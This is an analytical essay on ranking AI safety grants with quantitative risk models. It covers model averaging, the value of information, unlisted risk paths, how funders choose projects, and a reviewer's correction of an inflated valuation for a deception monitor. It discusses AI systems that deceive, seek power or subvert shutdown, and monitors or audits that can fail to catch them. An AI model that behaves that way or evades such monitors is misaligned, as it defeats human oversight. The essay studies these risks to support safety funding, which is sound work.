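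In their September 2026 paper, Jackson and colleagues describe an emerging consensus on using several risk models at a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and AI governance. They give two reasons. First, different questions need different models. Deciding whether an AI system has crossed a risk threshold requires accuracy near the threshold, while choosing between safeguards requires an accurate account of how each one prevents harm. Second, comparing models shows which assumptions affect the answer most.

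The paper also argues that risk models can disagree about the total risk and still be useful, as long as they agree about which interventions are best. This is encouraging for funders, who mostly need a ranking of interventions. But the paper presents this as a possibility and doesn't test it on a set of risk models.

One way to combine models is Bayesian model averaging, which researchers use in climate science, epidemiology and weather forecasting. Each model starts with a weight, which is the probability that it is the right one. Evidence then changes the weights:

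New weight of a model = (old weight × probability of the evidence under that model) / (the sum of the same product for all the models)

The value of a project is its average across the models:

Average reduction in risk = sum of (weight × reduction under that model)

Averaging models can work well when there are data to test it. A report for the NRC describes averaging four models of underground permeability, a measure of how easily fluid passes through rock or soil. The researchers predicted the data from each borehole using the data from the others. The average did better than any single model on two measures of accuracy.

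### One audit under three models

Suppose a funder can afford only one of two projects. The first would produce an interpretability audit that fails 30% of the time on its three paths, not counting any failures it shares with earlier barriers. The second would lower the failure probability of scalable alignment from 0.45 to 0.30. For simplicity, assume that either project would succeed and that every developer would use the results.

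In model A, all barriers fail independently, as in the original bowtie. The audit removes 0.7 × 6.2 = 4.3 points, and the alignment project removes 0.15 × 12.9 = 1.9.

In models B and C, the existing barriers on the deceptive alignment and value lock-in paths fail together. Each path is then only as safe as its best barrier, scalable alignment, which fails with probability 0.45. The risk from the deceptive alignment path rises from 0.027 to 0.20 × 0.45 = 0.090, and the risk from the value lock-in path rises from 0.015 to 0.12 × 0.45 = 0.054. The other four paths don't change, and the total risk is 22.7%.

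Models B and C differ only in how they treat the audit. In B, the audit is independent of whatever defeats the existing barriers. It has more risk left to remove than in A, so it removes 0.7 × (0.0198 + 0.090 + 0.054) = 0.115, or 11.5 points. In C, whatever defeats the existing barriers also defeats the audit, so the audit helps only on the power-seeking path, where it removes 0.7 × 0.0198 = 0.014, or 1.4 points.

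The alignment project removes 5.3 points in both B and C. Lowering the failure probability of the best barrier from 0.45 to 0.30 lowers the joint failure probability by the same amount, and the project also reduces risk on the self-improvement path. This estimate assumes that the improved training overcomes part of the shared cause of failure, which researchers would have to show.

The weights below are invented:

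| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | – |
| Total risk | 12.4% | 22.7% | 22.7% | 17.6% |
| Audit removes (points) | 4.3 | 11.5 | 1.4 | **5.4** |
| Alignment project removes (points) | 1.9 | 5.3 | 5.3 | **3.6** |
| Better project | Audit | Audit | Alignment | Audit |

A and B are the kind of models that the workshop paper describes, since their totals differ by ten points but they rank the projects the same way. B and C give the same total and the same present risk for every path, but they rank the projects in opposite orders. People can therefore agree about how dangerous AI is and still disagree about what to fund. Comparing models of today's risk wouldn't reveal the difference between B and C, because it appears only once the audit is added.

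The common-cause failures that Zhu studied likewise seemed unimportant until someone proposed a change to the plant.

### Objections to putting weights on the models

The audit's lead in the weighted average depends on weights that nobody has measured, so they are only opinions. Researchers could check each borehole prediction against data they had held back, and weather forecasters can check theirs the next day, but AI has no comparable record. Jackson and colleagues point out that analysts can't test a model of catastrophe against outcomes that have never occurred and that the model is meant to prevent.

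Drouin and colleagues accept that analysts can weight alternative models, but say this isn't typical even in nuclear engineering. The exceptions they mention are a 1990 study of severe accidents and a method for estimating earthquake hazards.

Models A, B and C may all be wrong. Giving them weights that add up to 1 assumes that one is correct, but they share the same six threats and the same weakly supported inputs. New evidence would move weight among them and could eventually give almost all of it to the least bad model, even if it was still badly wrong.

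Because the models share inputs, agreement between them is also weaker evidence that their estimates are right. Jackson and colleagues write that confidence should increase when models built on different assumptions reach similar estimates, which is reasonable if the models could be wrong in different ways. All three models here put the risk from malicious misuse at 2.5 points, but only because each uses the figure from the same preprint.

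The result of weighting models equally depends on how the analyst divides up the possibilities. With a third of the weight on each model, the audit averages 5.7 points and the alignment project 4.2. Suppose the analyst then adds two more versions of C, which propose different shared causes but give the same results. With five equally weighted models, the audit averages 4.0 and the alignment project 4.7, so the alignment project now ranks higher even though the analyst has no new evidence.

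An average can also depend mostly on one alarming model. B has a quarter of the weight but supplies more than half of the audit's 5.4 points. A funder who sees only the average might not realise that the models predict the audit will remove 4.3, 11.5 and 1.4 points, and that none of them predicts 5.4.

These are good reasons to distrust the average, but a funder who refuses to weight the models still makes a judgement. Using only the original bowtie, for example, gives model A a weight of 1. Some decision rules don't need weights, but they disagree here. Choosing the project with the better worst case favours the alignment project, which always removes at least 1.9 points, compared with 1.4 for the audit. Choosing the project with the smaller maximum regret favours the audit, because a funder who picked it would miss out on at most about 4 points (in model C), compared with about 6 for the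 alignment project (in model B).

It is better to show the results for every model and then calculate how large a weight would change the decision. If A stays twice as likely as B, the audit has the higher average until C's weight reaches 0.48. A funder therefore only has to judge whether C is about as likely as the other two models combined, and doesn't need to defend a precise figure of 0.25. If the funder rules out B, the audit has the higher average only until C's weight reaches 0.38. Evidence that alignment techniques share many weaknesses is a reason to take both thresholds seriously.

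### What it is worth to learn which model is right

If the funder has to choose now, the audit is the better choice on average, at 5.4 points. If the funder could learn the right model first, they would choose the audit in A and B and the alignment project in C. The expected reduction would then be:

0.5 × 4.3 + 0.25 × 11.5 + 0.25 × 5.3 = 6.4 points

Learning the right model is therefore worth 6.4 − 5.4 = 1.0 point. Decision theorists call this the expected value of perfect information. In general:

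Value of information = average result of choosing after learning − result of the best choice without learning

All of the gain comes from C, the only model under which the funder would switch. C has a 0.25 chance of being right, and switching would then gain 5.3 − 1.4 = 3.9 points, so the expected gain is again about 1.0 points.

This gives a way to credit research that produces knowledge instead of a safeguard. The value depends on the exact question. Consider two studies:

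- The first finds out whether the existing barriers fail together. If they don't, A is right and the audit is the better project. If they do, B and C are equally likely, and the audit still leads by an average of 6.4 points to 5.3. The funder would choose the audit either way, so the study is worth nothing for this decision.
- The second finds out whether the audit fails on the systems that got past the existing barriers. It distinguishes C from the other two models, so it is worth the full 1.0 point.

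The first study's value of zero is sensitive to the weights on B and C. If they were 0.15 and 0.35, evidence that the barriers fail together would favour the alignment project, and the study would be worth 0.5 points. The study could also be important for a different decision. A regulator with a limit of 15% would accept the risk in A but reject it in B or C, so only the first study would answer the regulator's question.

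### How good does the evidence need to be?

Even a few realistic tests could capture most of the 1.0 point. Suppose auditors could examine real deceptive systems that had already got past every other barrier. The audit misses each one with probability 0.3 in A and B but always misses in C, so finding even one would rule out C.

If the audit misses the first system, the weight on C rises from 0.25 to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.3) = 0.53, which makes the alignment project slightly better. Testing one such system is worth about 0.2 points, testing two 0.7, and testing three 0.9, provided the results are independent.

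Nobody has such systems to test, so researchers would have to audit models with planted flaws that monitoring had missed. Jackson and colleagues recommend experiments of this kind, which check one part of a risk model when it is impossible to check the whole. But the results may not hold for flaws that arise naturally.

If such an experiment had an 80% chance of giving the right answer about natural flaws, whichever model is correct, it would be worth only about 0.25 points. It would correctly steer the funder away from the audit in most cases where C is right, but it would sometimes wrongly do so when A or B is right. If the chance of a right answer were below 73%, the experiment would be worth nothing for this choice, because even a bad result for the audit wouldn't justify switching projects. Making the planted flaws more realistic could therefore be worth more than testing more of them.

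The 1.0-point value also applies only if the choice is between two finished safeguards. A grant usually only raises the chance that a safeguard will exist. If each grant would raise the chance of its safeguard existing by 0.03, learning the right model beforehand would be worth 0.03 × 1.0 = 0.03 points. The usual discounts for timing, adoption and what would have happened anyway apply to the study too. A funder who can afford both projects gains nothing from the study for this decision, because they would fund both whatever the result.

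The same finding can improve decisions by several funders, a regulator choosing which safeguard to require, and companies deciding what to build. The analyst can add up these improvements, but the sum should include only changes that don't depend on each other. If a funder switches to the alignment project and a company then adopts the result, the reduction in risk counts once.

Some doubt will remain after any study. Touzet and colleagues expect deep uncertainty about AI systems to last as long as developers train them in the current way, since nobody designs their internal parts from first principles. The weights can become outdated when systems change. Workshop participants generally thought that events such as the release of a much more capable system or the failure of a central assumption should prompt updates to risk models. A funder could apply the same rule to the weights by reconsidering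 C whenever a new system gets past two supposedly different checks.

### Paths that nobody has listed

All three models contain the same six paths, so averaging them can't reveal a seventh. Jackson and colleagues report a concern raised at the workshop that many current methods may in effect give a lower bound on risk, because they cover only some of the ways things could go wrong. This is true even in cybersecurity, where analysts have detailed catalogues of attacks. For loss of control, there are no past cases to show what is missing.

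The bowtie's total of 12.4% is a lower bound only if its existing entries are right. Unlisted paths are a reason to expect more risk than a model shows, but if the probabilities of the six threats are too high, the true total could be below 12.4% even with several paths missing.

Some omissions are known. Gradual loss of control, for instance, doesn't fit the bowtie's six threats well. Drouin and colleagues advise analysts to add a known omission to the model or to show that it is too small to matter. One way to do this is a bounding analysis, which combines the worst credible outcome with the highest credible likelihood. In one of their examples, an analyst can leave out an initiating event if all of the following are true:

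- It occurs less than once in ten million years of reactor operation.
- It is less frequent than 1% of the core damage frequency from internal events.
- It doesn't directly damage the core or open a way out of the containment building.

Nobody can put such a low limit on gradual loss of control. But an analyst can calculate how much risk the missing path would have to carry to change a decision. The audit's average is 1.7 points higher than the alignment project's. Suppose the alignment project would remove a third of the risk on the missing path, as it does on the self-improvement path, and the audit would remove none. The missing path would then have to carry more than 5.2 points of risk for the alignment project to rank above the audit. A funder may find it easier to judge whether that is plausible than to estimate the path's risk from scratch.

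### Why the model can't value a barrier on an unknown path

For paths that nobody has thought of, the analyst lacks even a description. Let U be the total risk on those paths, let s be the share of it that a new barrier could affect, and let q be the barrier's failure probability there. The extra benefit is:

s × (1 − q) × U

The bowtie doesn't provide any of these three numbers, and estimating them from the listed paths could be misleading because the unlisted paths are not a random sample. People may have overlooked them because they work differently from the listed ones, and a barrier designed for the listed paths may not affect them at all. For example, the audit covers 49.5% of the listed risk and fails 30% of the time. If U were 5 points, applying those figures to the unlisted paths would give a reduction of 0.495 × 0.7 × 5 = 1.7 points, but the actual reduction could be zero.

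*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that a safeguard is useful if it addresses the particular mechanism of failure and still works under the conditions in which the failure occurs. Researchers can't check either requirement for a mechanism that nobody has described. The audit is especially doubtful here because auditors tend to find the problems they think to look for.

Nuclear regulators also face unknown failures. Drouin and colleagues state that no analysis can address a failure mode that nobody knows about. Regulators instead rely on measures that can help even when nobody predicted the accident: several layers of protection, safety margins, and monitoring the plant after a change to catch unexpected effects.

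The same reasoning supports giving some extra credit to AI safeguards that work whatever the cause of the problem. For example, a company might limit a new system's access and widen it in stages, or make sure staff can disconnect any system within a minute. Limits on computing power may also slow a dangerous system regardless of its goals. Audits for hidden goals and filters for one kind of attack are more specialised.

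An analyst can adapt the borehole experiment to test whether a barrier is general. They imagine that nobody had thought of one of the six listed paths, and ask whether a barrier designed for the other five would have stopped it anyway. An audit designed to find power-seeking and value lock-in would probably have caught some deceptive systems too, but it would have done little against people misusing an aligned system. Repeating this for each path gives a rough idea of how well the barrier would work against unlisted paths, though the six listed paths may resemble each other more than they resemble the missing ones.

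Two teams can also estimate how many paths are missing by listing paths independently. Suppose one team finds six paths, the other finds eight, and four are on both lists. The second team found four of the first team's six, or two-thirds. If its eight paths are also two-thirds of all the paths, there are 12 in total, and two are on neither list. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will have read the same papers and overlooked the same things. The count doesn't measure how much risk the missing paths carry.

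The analyst should therefore report any extra credit separately from the calculated reduction, with the assumed value of U beside it. If unlisted paths carried 5 points of risk and a general-purpose barrier removed a fifth of that, the barrier would receive 1 extra point. The analyst should use the same U for every project and never let the combined credit exceed it. Credit should go to a specific barrier, such as disconnecting a system within a minute, and not to a whole research field.

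A replacement for today's AI systems could deserve negative credit, because it may bring unlisted paths of its own.

Research that discovers a missing path can be valued like other information. Suppose researchers find a path that carries 6 points of risk, and the alignment project would remove a third of that risk while the audit would remove none. The alignment project's average would rise from 3.6 to 5.6 points, just ahead of the audit's 5.4, and the discovery would improve the funder's choice by about 0.3 points. The discovery could be worth far more if it led someone to build a new barrier. A barrier that failed half the time on that path would remove 3 points. That reduction would require both the discovery and the barrier, so a funder should count the 3 points only once across the two projects.

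## Using the result to choose projects, and the case against relying on it

A funder who sees only that the interpretability audit grant is worth 0.040 percentage points can't tell which parts of that figure came from evidence and which from guesswork. A short table of figures that the funder can check or dispute is more useful:

| What to report | Audit grant |
|---|---|
| What success would change | A new barrier on the paths for power-seeking, deceptive alignment and value lock-in |
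| Ceiling | 6.2 points, half of the bowtie's total risk |
| Risk removed if every developer used the audit | 0.8 to 4.3 points, central estimate 2.6 |
| Value of the grant | 0.0004 to 0.28 points, central estimate 0.040 |
| Credit for unlisted paths | None |
| Break-even | Matches the rival alignment grant if it raises the chance of success by 4.9 percentage points instead of 3 |
| Models that reverse the ranking | Depends on how many developers adopt the rival's result |

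The analyst should leave the funder's preferences out of the table. Paté-Cornell (2025) argues in *Quantitative Risk Analysis* that a risk analysis should rest on facts and be independent of what the decision maker wants, while the decision itself also depends on the decision maker's attitude to risk. Two funders could accept every figure above and still choose differently if one wants the best average result and the other the best worst case.

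### Break-even tests

A break-even figure shows how far one input would have to move before the decision changed. The rival grant, which would improve scalable alignment, is worth 0.065 points. With an adoption factor of 0.5 and 2.64 points removed if every developer used the audit, the audit grant matches it when:

(p₁ − p₀) × 0.5 × 2.64 = 0.065, so p₁ − p₀ = 0.049

The funder now has one question to answer, which is whether this grant could plausibly raise the chance of success by 4.9 percentage points. The same division works for the other inputs, changing one at a time:

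| Input | Present estimate | Needed to match the alignment grant |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in the chance of success | 3 percentage points | 4.9 percentage points |
| Adoption factor | 0.5 | 0.81 |
| Risk removed if every developer used it | 2.6 points | 4.3 points |
| Cost, if the alignment grant costs $10 million | $10 million | $6.1 million |

An adoption factor of 0.81 is just above the top of the plausible range, and 4.3 points is the result for an audit whose failures don't overlap at all with those of earlier barriers. An increase of 4.9 percentage points is well within its range, but under the doubling rule for research spending it would take about $40 million instead of $23 million. The easiest way for the audit team to win is probably to request less funding.

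The analyst should repeat the comparison under each rival model. In model A all barriers fail independently, in B the existing barriers on two paths fail together, and in C the audit fails along with them. With an audit that otherwise misses 30% of dangerous systems, the two grants have these values in points:

| Model | Audit grant | Alignment grant, adoption factor 1 | Alignment grant, adoption factor 0.5 |
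|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.065 | 0.065 | 0.032 |
| B | 0.172 | 0.178 | 0.089 |
| C | 0.021 | 0.178 | 0.089 |

If every developer adopts the new training method, the alignment grant at least ties in all three models. If the grant's adoption factor is only 0.5, the audit leads in models A and B. With the central estimate of 0.040 for the audit, the grant falls behind once its adoption factor drops below 0.61. The funder would therefore learn more by asking who would use the new method than by refining any of the audit's figures.

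### How funders choose alignment research now

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project, a grant programme, in July 2025 with partners from government, industry and philanthropy. Under AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, first-stage reviewers assess whether a proposal is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team is likely to deliver. Each partner may then score full applications by its own criteria. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, more than 800 teams applied and 101 were shortlisted. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 received grants, including LawZero's Scientist AI.

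Some of these criteria correspond to terms in the formula for a grant's value. Feasibility and the quality of the team affect p₁, and actionability affects adoption. But the guidance has no criterion for how much risk a project would remove, or for whether someone else would do the work anyway. AISI does consider the second question in a separate programme, the Challenge Fund, where it wants applicants to offer research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding".

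The innovation criterion could reverse the ranking in the example. It favours work that goes beyond incremental improvements, and the alignment grant only makes an existing barrier somewhat better. But original work is less likely to be under way elsewhere, so innovation may be a rough proxy for a low p₀.

Applicants can't infer a ranking of topics from AISI's research agenda either. AISI's *Our priority research areas* says it covers some topics in more detail mainly because AISI and its collaborators have worked on them, not because they matter more. The programme's future is also uncertain, since AISI's *The Alignment Project* says a similar round is unlikely in 2026.

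The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets priorities by agreement. It combines proposals from the International AI Safety Report and other agendas, and the draft was revised through several rounds of comments from more than 100 participants from 13 countries. This is a good way to find topics that many experts consider important, but it doesn't show which of two listed projects to fund, and an unpopular idea is unlikely to make the list. According to the document, structured risk analysis of the kind used in nuclear safety is "not yet widely used" for AI.

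The biggest private funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates that it gave $400 million to AI safety in 2025, compared with $60 million from the next largest, Longview Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) listed 21 technical research topics, with stars on the favourites and daggers on those that faced a high bar. It described the list as biased toward areas its evaluators knew. The daggered topics were more transparent AI architectures, conceptual work on the risks, and new moonshots for aligning superintelligence. These are largely the kinds of research that would change which paths exist or improve the risk model, which makes them the hardest to score.

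Coefficient Giving has since made its grantmaking faster and larger. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it says it expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety in 2026. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Staff approved $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety 12 days after the first conversation about it. They also approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, because they were highly confident in it.

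Some of the underlying analysis is more structured. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes training placements at the funder and includes written assessments of a project's importance, neglectedness and tractability, with interviews of outside experts. These three criteria correspond roughly to how much risk a safeguard would remove, how little others are spending on it, and how much each doubling of effort would help.

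None of these documents describes a quantitative risk model, though funders may use one privately. Risk modelling does influence some priorities, but less directly. The essay *Engineering a Safer World* describes AISI's 2024 modelling of loss of control and similar work that now informs priorities at the Future of Life Foundation.

### Measuring research instead of risk

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy organisation, built a quantitative model for choosing between programmes that bring people into the field. The model measures benefit in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) and doesn't estimate risk. One QARY is a year of work by a research scientist of average ability for the machine learning field, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant as adversarial robustness (making AI systems resist deliberate attempts to fool them). Work counts for more if the researcher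 is more able or the topic is more relevant, and for less if it happens later or the researcher may leave the field. A programme's benefit is the expected number of QARYs with it minus the expected number without it.

CAIS considered measuring benefits in hundredths of a percentage point of existential risk. That would make very different programmes comparable, but only with strong assumptions about how research affects the final outcome. Evidence about how many researchers a programme attracts and what they go on to study is easier to find and arrives sooner. The main drawback of QARYs is that they give no value to the work of politicians or lobbyists.

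QARYs also allow rough comparisons between organisations. One estimate in the discussion of *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* assumes that each new researcher costs $30,000 and contributes ten QARYs, or 333 per million dollars. CAIS's figure for its undergraduate stipends was 340.

QARYs still depend on judgements about risk, because the weight for a topic's relevance contains them. CAIS estimated that a competition on detecting hidden triggers in AI models produced 26 QARYs for $65,000. For a hypothetical competition with $15,000 less prize money and a more relevant topic, designing AI systems that avoid seeking power, the estimate rose to 490 QARYs. This was about 19 times as many, almost entirely because of the topic's weight. A funder choosing between an interpretability audit and better alignment training would need that weight, and QARYs provide no way to work it out.

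The discount for later research is another judgement. CAIS assumed that each year of delay makes research 20% less valuable, so one year of work now is worth about six years of work eight years from now. Someone who thought research becomes 20% more valuable each year, because future AI systems will be better to study, would value 0.23 years of work eight years from now as much as one year of work now. CAIS found that changing this rate can change which programmes rank highest.

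QARYs are a sensible measure for training programmes and conferences, where nobody yet knows what the participants will discover. They are less useful for proposals about a particular safeguard.

### The case against scoring

Every step from the bowtie to the value of a grant involves judgement, and multiplying weak estimates doesn't make them more reliable. A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* doubted that breaking a risk into steps helps, even in cybersecurity, and guessed that asking experts directly about the outcome would give better estimates. An experienced grantmaker may also know things about a team that the model leaves out.

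Practice won't necessarily improve the scores either, because nobody will ever find out whether a grant lowered the risk of losing control of AI by 0.04 points, whereas someone who funds malaria prevention can check whether cases fell. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's report describes assessing loss-of-control risk as "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science".

Applicants also have an incentive to exaggerate, and proposing a new safeguard makes this easier. A team improving an existing barrier has to work with the paths already in the model, while a team proposing a new one can choose its paths, its failure probability and the competing projects it mentions. It can even add a path that only its own safeguard would block. A reviewer might accept a 30% increase in any one input, but five such increases make the result 3.7 times as large.

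The score can also miss harm. The Singapore report warns of "safetywashing", in which researchers use safety to justify work that has no net safety benefit. Its example is methods for overseeing highly capable systems, which could also help developers build systems that people can't reliably monitor. A calculation that counts only the risk a safeguard removes would overstate the value of such work because it omits the new danger.

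The most serious objection is that requiring numbers could exclude good ideas before anyone knows how they might be used. AISI gave one grant to economists who study how rules and incentives could shape the behaviour of AI systems, and another to physicists who want the results of AI training to follow a known probability distribution. Neither project has an obvious place in the bowtie. If AISI had required a failure probability, the researchers would have had to invent one or propose something narrower. Over time, a funder with this requirement would probably receive more proposals for small improvements to existing barriers, because those are the easiest to score.

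Scoring also takes time. One person spending two working days on each of the 800 applications to the Alignment Project would need more than six years to value them all. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its impact.

### The case for scoring

A funder who chooses the alignment grant over the audit is acting as if enough developers will use the new training method, even if nobody has written down the 0.61. An unwritten assumption is harder to challenge and easier to adjust in favour of a familiar topic or a well-liked team. Open Philanthropy deserves credit for admitting its bias toward familiar areas, but applicants can't tell from such a general admission which judgement to dispute.

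Scoring by criteria can also overrate a project that has no value. Suppose reviewers rate a proposal from 0 to 5 on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team, then add up the ratings. An otherwise excellent project that nobody would ever use could score 0 on actionability and still total 20 out of 25. Under the formula for a grant's value, the same project would be worth zero, because the formula multiplies by an adoption factor.

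An analyst can work out a ceiling in minutes without estimating a failure probability. If a proposal's claimed value exceeds its ceiling, the claim is wrong within the model, however impressive the supporting research is.

Some errors also partly cancel when a funder compares two projects. If the bowtie's probability for deceptive alignment is twice as high as it should be, it inflates the value of both the audit and the alignment grant. The ranking can therefore be more reliable than either estimate, although errors that affect only one project can still distort it.

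Writing out the structure also shows where people disagree. Two reviewers might both give the audit four out of five, one because it would catch power-seeking systems and the other because companies would adopt it quickly, and each may reject the other's reason. If they write down the paths and the adoption factor, they can see that their disagreement about power-seeking systems changes the ceiling from 6.2 points to 4.2, and decide whether to settle it.

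These arguments support a limited use of scoring. A funder can use ceilings to reject impossible claims and break-even figures to decide what to investigate, but shouldn't choose between projects based on a gap as small as the one between 0.040 and 0.065. The full calculation is only worth doing for expensive proposals that have passed an initial review. At the same two days each, the 101 shortlisted applications would take one person less than a year. Someone other than the applicant should choose the paths. The funder should also reserve part of the budget for early ideas that nobody can score, and judge them by what could be learned from them.

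### A reviewer's check of a faulty valuation

Suppose a team wants to build a monitor that reads an AI agent's internal activity while it works and shuts the agent down at signs of deception. The team claims that the grant is worth 6.7 points of risk and gives this calculation:

- The monitor covers all six paths and misses 6% of dangerous systems, the miss rate from a test of probes: 0.94 × 12.4 = 11.7 points.
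- It also improves the existing interpretability and monitoring barrier, cutting its failure probability from 0.5 to 0.3: 0.2 × 8.4 = 1.7 points.
- The project has a 50% chance of success: 0.5 × (11.7 + 1.7) = 6.7 points.

A monitor can't remove 13.4 points from a total risk of 12.4, so the reviewer can see that something is wrong before checking any evidence. The team has counted the monitor twice, as a new barrier and as an improvement to an old one. Removing the 1.7 points lowers the claim to 5.8.

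The reviewer then checks the six paths. On the misuse path, the AI system is obeying the people who misuse it, so it has no need to deceive them. Runaway self-improvement could happen with the developers' full approval, and a system whose goals nobody can correct might be open about them. On the subverted shutdown path, the hardware failsafe and the kill switches have already failed, so the monitor could raise an alarm but couldn't stop anything. That leaves power-seeking, with 1.98 points of risk, and deceptive alignment, with 2.70.

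The 6% miss rate comes from a test whose questions already named the correct hidden goal, but a monitor in use wouldn't know that goal. The reviewer judges that the monitor would miss 40% of dangerous systems on the power-seeking path and 70% on the deceptive alignment path, where other monitoring has already failed. With those miss rates, the monitor would remove 0.6 × 1.98 + 0.3 × 2.70 = 2.0 points.

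The team also assumed that every developer would use the monitor, but the reviewer expects actual adoption to deliver half the benefit of full adoption. Several other groups are working on similar monitors, and the reviewer estimates a 45% chance that one of them will succeed in time without this grant. The grant therefore adds only 5 percentage points to the chance of success, not 50.

| After each correction | Risk removed if every developer used it (points) | Adoption factor | Chance credited to the grant | Value (points) |
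|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original claim | 13.4 | 1 | 0.50 | 6.7 |
| Count the monitor once | 11.7 | 1 | 0.50 | 5.8 |
| Keep only the paths it could interrupt | 4.4 | 1 | 0.50 | 2.2 |
| Use realistic failure probabilities | 2.0 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Allow for partial adoption | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Subtract what would happen anyway | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.05 | **0.050** |

The original figure was more than 130 times too high. The double counting was the easiest error to spot but made the least difference. Ignoring the other groups inflated the value tenfold. The correction for ignoring them depends on the reviewer's own estimate of 45%, so the team should have a chance to dispute it, for example by showing that the other monitors work only on small models.

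At 0.050 points, the project is still competitive with the audit at 0.040 and the alignment grant at 0.065. To match the alignment grant, the project would have to raise the chance of success by 6.5 percentage points instead of 5. The reviewer should reject the team's valuation but keep the project under consideration.
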